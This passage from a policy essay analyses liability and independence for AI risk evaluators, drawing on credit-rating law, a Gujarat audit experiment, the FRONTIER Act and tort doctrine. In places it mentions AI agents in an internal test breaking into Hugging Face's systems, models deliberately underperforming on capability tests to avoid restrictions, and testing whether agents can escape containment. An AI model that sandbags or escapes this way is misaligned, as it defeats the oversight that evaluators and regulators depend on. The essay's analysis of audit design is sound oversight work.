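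The study could not show whether the Act prevented misses, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of getting an investment-grade rating, the higher part of the scale. The sample also did not include the mortgage securities that had caused the trouble. Dimitrov and colleagues found a drawback of the Act among ratings that had been working fairly well, and they warn that their results may not apply to the kind that had failed.

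### Why a frightened agency tells investors less

Dimitrov and colleagues explain their results with a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris. In his example, a social scientist advises a politician on affirmative action. She fears that opposing it will make her look racist, so she recommends it whatever her research shows. The politician knows this and so learns nothing from her advice.

A rating agency that people already suspect of favouring its clients has a similar problem. A high rating may look like more favouritism, even if the agency has good evidence for it, so the agency may give a lower one. Suppose 100 companies out of 1,000 are in serious trouble, and an agency downgrades 80 of them along with 20 sound companies. 80% of its downgrades are right. If it downgrades another 80 sound companies to protect itself, only 44% are right. Investors can't tell which downgrades are defensive,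 so they react less to all of them.

To test this explanation, the researchers compared industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, was a weak competitor with those where it was stronger. Earlier research had found that S&P and Moody's protected their reputations more carefully where Fitch was weak, presumably because they had more future profit to lose there. In the quarter of the sample where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a speculative rating were 2.27 times as high after the Act, the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high, and the average fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 1.485% to 0.402%. Elsewhere the odds of a false warning were only 1.35 times as high, and ratings did not become significantly harsher. If the Act had simply corrected inflated ratings, the biggest changes should have come where Fitch was strong, since ratings there had been more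 generous.

The timing fits as well, because ratings became harsher as the bill got closer to passing. But agencies also became harsher after the 2001 recession, without any such law, so some of the change may have been a normal reaction to a crisis. The pattern involving Fitch did not appear after 2001, and it is the best evidence that the Act mattered.

### Where later research disagrees

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015), in *The New Rules of the Rating Game*, got a different result for investors' reactions. They used data from 2003 to 2014 and included financial companies:

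| Average price change around a downgrade | Before the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of non-financial companies | −0.71% | −1.12% |
| Bonds of financial companies | −0.59% | −0.31% |

Downgrades of non-financial companies seem to have become more informative, although Dimitrov and colleagues found the reverse for this group. One likely reason for the difference is that Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period ran until July 2010 and so included the financial crisis, when bond prices reacted most strongly, according to Jankowitsch and colleagues. Some of the apparent loss of information after the Act may therefore just reflect calmer markets. Jankowitsch and colleagues treated the crisis as a separate period. They also followed prices for 90 working days on each side of a rating change, compared with a few days in the earlier study.

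They attribute the weaker reaction in finance to banks being harder to rate. An agency may do less analysis when both mistakes and good analysis are expensive. If so, liability is less likely to improve assessments of complicated subjects, and AI models are surely more complicated than most companies.

Jankowitsch and colleagues found that investors increasingly anticipated upgrades before the rating agencies announced them, and suggest that the agencies had become reluctant to issue upgrades because doing so could get them sued.

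The false alarms also did harm outside the bond market. Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, compared companies with low ratings to similar companies with none. After the Act, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less. A further downgrade would have been expensive for them, and they apparently held back to avoid one. Some of the abandoned projects may have been bad, but even financially sound companies cut back. Their employees and suppliers would have lost work because the companies feared a downgrade that might never have come.

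### How punishing misses produces false alarms

Investors and regulators may both take action against a credit rating agency that gives a high rating to a company that then defaults. If the agency rates a sound company too low, the company pays more interest, but probably nobody sues. Raising the penalties only for ratings that were too high therefore leads agencies to give lower ratings, unless they can avoid the penalties by doing better analysis.

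The same could happen to an AI evaluator. Suppose a false alarm would cost it $500,000 in future work, and a miss would cost it $1 million. By the rule for when to warn, it would be in the evaluator's interest to warn when a danger is more than 33% likely. If a court could also order it to pay $49 million after a miss, the threshold would fall to 1%. If the right threshold for society is 5%, the threat of a lawsuit would make an evaluator that warns too rarely warn too often instead. Damages of $8.5 million would put the threshold at 5%, but courts normally base damages on the victim's loss, without considering the evaluator's incentives.

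Requiring proof of negligence should reduce this problem, because an evaluator who tested carefully but missed a risk would owe nothing. This works only if judges can recognise careful testing. After a disaster, the test that would have caught the risk tends to look obvious, so an evaluator who expects to be judged in hindsight may still warn too often.

### If an AI evaluator is careless

Take the earlier example of the bank whose software agent leaked customer records, but suppose the reassuring report came from an outside evaluator. The developer hired the evaluator, who carelessly skipped half the tests.

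The developer could sue under its contract with the evaluator. The bank's claim would depend on how it got the report. If it found the report on the evaluator's website, it would probably lose under both *Ultramares* and *Caparo*, and an American court might also treat the report as protected speech. If the evaluator knew that the developer had ordered the report to persuade this particular bank, the bank would be more like the house buyer who relied on the surveyor. It would have a reasonable claim in England or Australia, and perhaps in parts of the United States.

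The bank's customers would have the weakest claim against the evaluator. The law on careless statements mainly protects people who relied on them, and most customers would never have seen the report. Many of the people AI harms are bystanders with the same problem. Hugging Face, for example, would have had it if an evaluator had wrongly approved the isolation of OpenAI's agents.

The result could be different if someone is physically injured. Lord Bridge stressed that a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property is very different from a duty to avoid costing them money. If a careless evaluator approved an AI system that set drug doses, an injured patient might succeed where a bank would fail. But the patient would still have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty and that its carelessness led to the injury. The link to the injury could be hard to prove if the developer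 would have released the system whatever the evaluator reported. The Australian councils did not have this difficulty, because they would not have bought the notes without the AAA rating.

A claimant would also have to show what a reasonable evaluator would have done. In 1924, a closer look at Stern's invoices and records would have exposed the false sales. AI testing is much newer, and experts could honestly disagree about which tests were necessary. The developer might be partly to blame, for example if it allowed too little time for testing or misled the evaluator. A court could then divide the damages, as the Australian court did between S&P and ABN Amro.

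### What a contract can disclaim

An evaluator can reduce its legal exposure in advance. Its contract could cap damages at its fee, and its report could state that it covers only one version of a model and that only the client may rely on it. Such wording often works. In 1963 the House of Lords decided that a bank would have owed a duty to a company that relied on its careless reference for a customer if the bank had not disclaimed responsibility.

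Disclaimers don't always work, though. The surveyor's disclaimer failed because British law restricts unfair contract terms, and in the Abu Dhabi case the judge would not let a disclaimer protect the agencies from a fraud claim. A court may be more willing to uphold a disclaimer against a large bank with its own engineers than against a small clinic that had no way to test the model.

The developer could also promise to cover any damages the evaluator has to pay, as the rating agencies asked bond sellers to do. Victims would then be more likely to be paid, since developers are usually richer than evaluators. But the evaluator would have less reason to be careful, and would depend even more on the company it was judging.

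### Protecting evaluators who act in good faith

A single large claim could close a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which charges AI companies no fees and so can't raise them to cover the risk of being sued. If such groups faced unlimited liability for missed dangers, they might refuse to publish their findings, including accurate warnings, just as the rating agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings.

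Evaluators may also need protection from developers. A launch delayed by a false alarm could cost a developer $100 million, and the developer would have lawyers and a contract to sue under. Although lawsuits over careless false alarms would in principle balance lawsuits over careless misses, a developer could afford to sue much more easily than scattered bystanders harmed by a miss. Even an unfounded threat to sue might persuade a small evaluator to soften its report. The present law may therefore push AI evaluators towards missing risks, although Dodd-Frank seems to have pushed rating agencies the other way.

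Careless people usually act in good faith, so protecting everyone who acts in good faith would protect them too. The junior accountant who failed to check Stern's sales, for example, apparently believed they were real. With complete protection, people who had no contract with the evaluator could not sue over work like his.

Free public research could reasonably be treated differently from a certificate that an evaluator sells to help a developer win customers. A researcher who publishes the tests, their limits and their source of funding could be liable only for dishonesty or recklessness, whether the report was too alarming or too reassuring. A paid certificate could carry liability for negligence within fixed limits. For example, it might name the hospitals that could rely on it, cover one version of a model for a year, and cap total damages at $20 million. The evaluator would then know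 the most it could lose before setting a fee, much as S&P could have worked out how much buyers of the Rembrandt notes stood to lose. To avoid rewarding needless warnings, the contract could also make the evaluator repay its fee and fund a retest if it carelessly reported a danger that didn't exist.

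## Who chooses and pays the assessor

A client can replace an assessor as soon as it receives an unwelcome judgment, years before a court might punish the assessor for a careless one. Suppose an AI evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 on each audit and expects to do eight more for the same developer. If a harsh report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to take that work elsewhere, the evaluator loses an expected $400,000 in future profit, four times its profit on the audit.

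An evaluator's findings can favor the client without any bribe or threat. Evaluators who find fewer problems will tend to keep more clients, and an honest evaluator who works closely with a company may come to see doubtful cases the company's way.

### Ratings for sellers and ratings for investors

Bond sellers pay the large credit rating agencies to rate their bonds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of how this affects ratings. They compared two teams inside one agency that both judged CDOs, the repackaged pools of debt that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. One team had a commercial role and the other did internal surveillance. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Differences between agencies can't explain this gap, and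 the most likely explanation is that the commercial team had clients to please.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies that issued the bonds and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. If the agencies had differed only in method, we would not expect the gap to depend on how much money the client might bring in.

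Charging investors also has problems. Once a rating leaks, other investors can use it without paying, and a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds might prefer a generous rating. Neither study could randomly assign who paid the assessor, but an experiment in India did.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the required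 samples.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
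- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The remaining plants, the control group, kept the old system. Near the end of the second year the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of these plants too, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For particles in boiler smoke, the share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) was:

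| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

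Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. So even if more honest firms volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the control group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for some of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

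The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better reports would probably have changed little without this enforcement.

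The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they did not count every cost of cleaning up.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have needed many more plants. Some would probably have done little alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but no surprise visits could keep the money and still invent the readings. Surprise visits would do less good if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor assigned at random for a fee of 10,000 rupees couldn't afford to take the samples.

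The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. The control group had no similar jump. The bonus is the most obvious explanation, but something else could have changed for these plants at the start of the year.

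Gujarat has since adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, explains that software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't assign a lenient one to a plant they favour. Duflo and colleagues warn that results could weaken over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

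### What a surprise visit could check at an AI company

Someone can measure the smoke from a chimney again a week later. Some claims in an AI risk assessment are like this, but others are not:

| Developer's claim | Could a surprise visit test it? |
|---|---|
| Filters against biological weapons are running on every platform | Yes |
| Agents in a test cannot reach the outside world | Yes, by trying to get out |
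| The model can solve 40% of a set of hacking problems | Roughly, because scores depend on the tester's methods |
| The chance that the model helps cause a disaster this year is below 1% | No |

The first two claims are like those that failed at Anthropic and OpenAI. In both cases, an outsider with the right access might have found the problem in an afternoon, but only if they had thought to look there.

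Capability tests are harder to recheck. Brundage and colleagues note that small differences in how evaluators run a test can change the results substantially, and that finding ways around a model's safeguards takes skill. Two evaluators can therefore get different scores without either having cheated. They might also get the same wrong score, for instance because the model deliberately underperformed to avoid triggering restrictions.

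A second visit cannot measure the true chance of a disaster. A regulator could pay evaluators for agreeing with a second team's estimate, but that would be reciprocal scoring, which pulls estimates towards the consensus.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that could avoid part of this problem. The inspector's employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have someone plant a known flaw in a model and then ask an evaluator to test it. An evaluator that missed most of the planted flaws would deserve little trust, whatever probabilities it reported. This would test skill and honesty together, but only for the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.

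### How AI evaluators get their work

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and usually keep the terms confidential. The terms often limit what the evaluator may publish, and some developers do not name their evaluators. Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer does. The field probably employs only a few hundred people full time.

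Philanthropy and the developers both fund evaluators. Even if a charity or a government paid every evaluator's salary, a developer could still refuse to work with a harsh critic. Voluntary AI testing has no rule against this, whereas plants in Gujarat could not turn away the auditor the researchers had assigned.

Some evaluators and developers have begun to change these practices. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In December 2025, METR, RAND and several other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Under its first standard, payment should not depend on results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest.

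### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the AI systems they use internally, as well as the models they sell. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know what an audit could have missed:

| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend weeks or a few months, relying heavily on what the company provides | $300,000–$600,000 |
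| 2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Look for deliberate, well-funded cheating, as in arms control | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers now and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Level 3 would be very difficult today, and level 4 is not yet feasible.

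A level 2 audit should catch sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results. But it depends on auditors sampling parts of the company that are typical of the rest. If they had sampled Anthropic's main products and not the platforms where contractors gave feedback, they could have concluded that the filters were working.

The proposal borrows its independence rules from financial auditing. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit. People who moved between auditors and developers would have to wait before working on related audits, and audit firms would keep consulting separate. No client should provide too much of an auditor's income, but that is hard to arrange with so few leading developers. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the point where a client threatens independence. An auditor whose clients all paid it equally, and who had no other income,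 would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. If only five companies needed the most demanding audits, it would get 20% of its income from each even if it audited all five. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

They also argue that fixing the fee in advance is not enough, because an auditor can still hope for the next contract. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and payment by businesses that use AI in risky settings. They do not choose between them because there is little evidence about which would work best, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

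The proposal lists more than 40 authors, some from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work from mandatory audits. That is also a conflict of interest, though these people know better than most how little access evaluators get.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress and the states

Several American lawmakers want to rely on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) for outside assessment. These are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers against safety outcomes. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Large developers below these thresholds would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety rules.

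The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant and revoke licences and write the rules on conflicts of interest. The official could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, though the bill does not require a different IVO to do it.

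The IVO would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two careful IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach different judgments if they valued the benefits differently.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In September it was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

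AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes other versions that states have tried. California's SB 813, which failed in the latest legislative session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

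Legal protection makes a certificate more valuable, which gives developers more reason to look for one that is easy to get. If a certificate saved a developer an average of $50 million in damages, the developer could pay several times the normal price of an audit and still save a large sum. The people it harmed would lose that compensation.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the federal bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits for catastrophic risk. Connecticut's certificates might still be allowed if they are optional, since they would then impose no duty.

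### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still select and pay their own IVOs under these plans, and favors compulsory insurance instead. A very similar arrangement went wrong in Gujarat, even though auditors there also needed a certificate and could lose it for false reports.

Supporters of IVOs answer that the present situation is worse. One of the people who developed the idea at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Even an IVO that wanted to please its client would have to sign a report and give the government access to its evidence, which is more than most evaluators do now. This is a good argument for having IVOs, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose them.

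Assessors compete to provide what the client wants, so competition may not raise standards as supporters expect. Supporters argue that private verifiers know the technology better than officials do, but in Gujarat competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. A developer might choose an independent verification organisation (IVO) with a reputation for strictness to reassure a sceptical customer, but it would have no such reason if it only wanted to satisfy the law.

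Their best reply is that the government would watch IVOs much more closely than Gujarat watched its auditors. There would be only a few IVOs, checking a few famous companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had recommended adequate fixes and the developer had ignored them. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

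Whether the threat of losing its licence deters an independent verification organisation (IVO) from writing lenient reports depends on how often someone rechecks its work. Suppose an IVO expects $30 million in future profits, $10 million of it from one developer. If a strict report has a 20% chance of losing that client, strictness costs the IVO $2 million on average. If a lenient report has a 4% chance of losing the IVO its licence, leniency costs $1.2 million on average, so the IVO earns more by being lenient. If regular rechecks raised the chance of losing the licence to 20%, leniency would cost $6 million, more than strictness.

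The bill would largely remove the other deterrent, the risk of being sued. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. These limits would protect IVOs from ruin and might persuade more good evaluators to apply, but an IVO that had merely been careless would owe nothing.

The licensing rules could also cause false alarms, because the bill lists missing a danger, but not raising a needless warning, as a reason to revoke a licence. The developer's ability to replace the IVO would discourage warnings, but the two pressures would balance only by luck. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints from some in the industry that the auditing rules in an earlier draft were too aggressive.

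### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Assessors who hope for a job or other work from the developer |
| Pooled funding | Withholding money after a harsh report | Pressure from whoever runs the pool |
| Public evaluators | Dependence on clients' fees | Political pressure and fear of blame |
| Repeat testing | False or careless readings | Judgments that nobody can measure |

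Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms took part in the second year. If only three evaluators are qualified to test for biological weapons risk, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, and a fixed term of perhaps three years could suit AI too. The developer could not end the term early, and the evaluator would gain nothing by trying to get it renewed.

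A pool would be cheap for the companies it covered. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Two level 2 audits a year at $1 million each, plus $400,000 for repeating a fifth of the work, would cost about 0.07% of that. Who runs the pool matters more than what it costs. If an industry body appointed the auditors, the developers would still collectively be the client.

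Public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute don't need to charge fees, and a government can give them legal powers of access. But officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster have reason to be too cautious, and a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed may be too lenient. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public oversight, partly to keep any single institution from having too much power over AI. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models illustrates their concern. A public evaluator could instead do the rechecks, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and leave most first assessments to private firms.

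Repeat testing is the easiest remedy to add to the existing bills, because the FRONTIER Act already lets an official order it. To work as it did in Gujarat, it would have to be routine and unannounced, with a different team doing the second test. It would also need to penalise overestimates of risk as well as underestimates. Gujarat's bonus rewarded readings close to the colleges' readings, so auditors had no reason to understate or exaggerate pollution. Evaluators could lose pay if retests repeatedly failed to reproduce their results, whether alarming or reassuring, unless the developer had fixed the problem between tests.

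## Suing the AI developer for its own safety judgment

An outside evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides whether to release it. If the developer wrongly judges the model safe, people harmed by the model can sue. They often have a stronger legal position than investors who sue an auditor or a rating agency, because their claim concerns what the model did, not just what someone wrote. For example, a patient injured by a medical chatbot can sue without having read the developer's safety report.

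### Three rules for the same mistake

Suppose a developer tests an AI medical assistant, concludes that dangerous errors are very unlikely, and sells it to clinics. The assistant then recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse trusts it and gives that dose, seriously injuring a patient.

To win a *negligence* claim against the developer, as against an auditor, the patient must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Testing as much as its competitors do may not protect the developer, because a court could decide that they all test too little. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found it careless not to have one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that sank.

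Under *strict liability*, the patient must show only that the assistant caused the injury, and careful testing is no defence. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

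*Product liability* mixes negligence and strict liability. The patient must show that the assistant was defective. To decide this, some courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to negligence. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, which is closer to strict liability. A product can also be defective because it lacked a warning.

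| Rule | What the patient must prove | If the developer tested carefully | Covers tests inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, which caused the injury | It usually wins | Yes |
| Product liability | A defect, which caused the injury | Depends on the test for a defect | No |
| Strict liability | The model caused the injury | It still pays | Yes, where the rule applies |

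American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot from Character Technologies was one. But Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that product liability covers only products a company has sold or distributed. Product liability would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were taking part in an internal OpenAI test.

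Hugging Face might also have trouble suing for negligence. If an AI system enters a database without damaging it, the owner may spend a lot of money investigating, but generally cannot recover that money under ordinary negligence law. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts borrow from criminal law, so that a victim could sue a careless developer when its model does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

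### Proving carelessness and its effect

The company that made a model has most of the knowledge about how it fails. A claimant therefore needs expert witnesses, but many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI developers, still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself when a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts already reason this way about some accidents. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a court could find fault without examining the software when a driverless car runs a red light.

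The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the injury, and normally has to prove that this is more likely than not. Suppose the developer of the medical assistant skipped a test that had a 40% chance of revealing the dosing error. The patient would lose, because the injury would probably have happened even if the developer had run the test. If courts applied this standard strictly, a developer could avoid liability for skipping any test that was likely to miss the problem.

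Courts often relax the standard when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 drug overdose case, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury can conclude that the act caused it. The patient could win on that reasoning. But judges don't have to relax the standard, and a developer can't know beforehand whether they will.

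### Should a careful developer pay?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law has a gap because it examines how carefully someone acted, not whether they should have acted at all. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would call the trip negligent if the driving was careful. Weil thinks AI developers could likewise escape liability if a model fails in a way that no known precaution could have prevented.

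Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also searched for cases in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is somewhat reassuring, but most cases so far have concerned familiar dangers such as suicide, for which precautions exist.

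His own objection to strict liability is that it would make developers too cautious. Suppose a model that finds security flaws would earn its developer $2 billion and bring other people $8 billion in benefits, but would also help criminals do $3 billion of damage on average, whatever precautions the developer took. Releasing it would leave the world $7 billion better off. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it could release the model, provided a jury recognised the benefits.

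If the benefits to other people were only $500 million, the release would leave the world $500 million worse off, and strict liability would rightly prevent it. A negligence rule would prevent it only if juries could tell the two models apart. So the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how much of AI's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and partly on how well juries can estimate that benefit.

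### The safety report in court

A developer's published assessment can help either side in a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to, and his family sued in August 2025. In its reply, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard as evidence that the model, GPT-4o, had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health. The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch the model a day before Google's rival product. If a jury believes the family, the scorecard will be evidence only that GPT-4o passed rushed tests.

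A report that identifies a danger may hurt the developer in court more than one that misses it. The report is evidence that the developer looked for problems, but also that it knew about this one, and a company that ignored a serious known risk can owe *punitive damages*, extra money meant to punish it.

California is using OpenAI's own reassurances and warnings against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies and misled the public by promising that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

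The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, also penalises developers of the most powerful models for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It exempts statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer may still be penalised for an honest but careless mistake. The ban covers statements that exaggerate risks as well as those that understate them.

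Large developers can also face a penalty for breaking their own published safety rules, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so a single maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the money does not go to victims.

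### When the damage is larger than the company

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an AI developer could lose at most $50 billion, which is everything it owns, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. A $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution saves society 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But under strict liability it saves the developer only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so the developer is better off financially without it.

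In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that strict liability makes firms take too little care when they can't pay for all the harm they might do. Negligence can still make them take proper care if their assets are above a certain level, which is lower than the harm itself. This is because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence, even if it causes harm.

Under negligence, the developer in the example would face a 1% chance of losing $50 billion if it skipped the precaution and no liability if it took it. The precaution is therefore worth $500 million to the developer, twice as much as under strict liability but only half of what it costs. To break even on the precaution, a developer would need to have $100 billion under negligence and $200 billion under strict liability.

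This advantage disappears if courts require strict proof of causation. The precaution would have prevented only half of such disasters, so victims could not show that its absence more likely than not caused their harm, and a careless developer might owe nothing.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes:

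| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average total cost to society | Average total cost to developer, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that, because it would pay $50 million for the programme and owe no damages. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy, so the lower standard would produce more safety.

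Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive programme, but on his figures that incentive is too weak. Without any safety programme, the developer would lose $100 million on average, so the threat of damages could not justify spending $200 million on the comprehensive one.

A developer that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless. Suppose it has $50 billion and expects to owe $80 billion when the trial ends in three years. If it does nothing, it will go bankrupt and its shareholders will lose their investment. They would lose nothing more if it caused a second disaster, so it has an incentive to rush out a risky model that could earn the missing $30 billion.

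### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by collecting some of the money before a disaster. If a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the risk it had taken, even if it had not been malicious or reckless.

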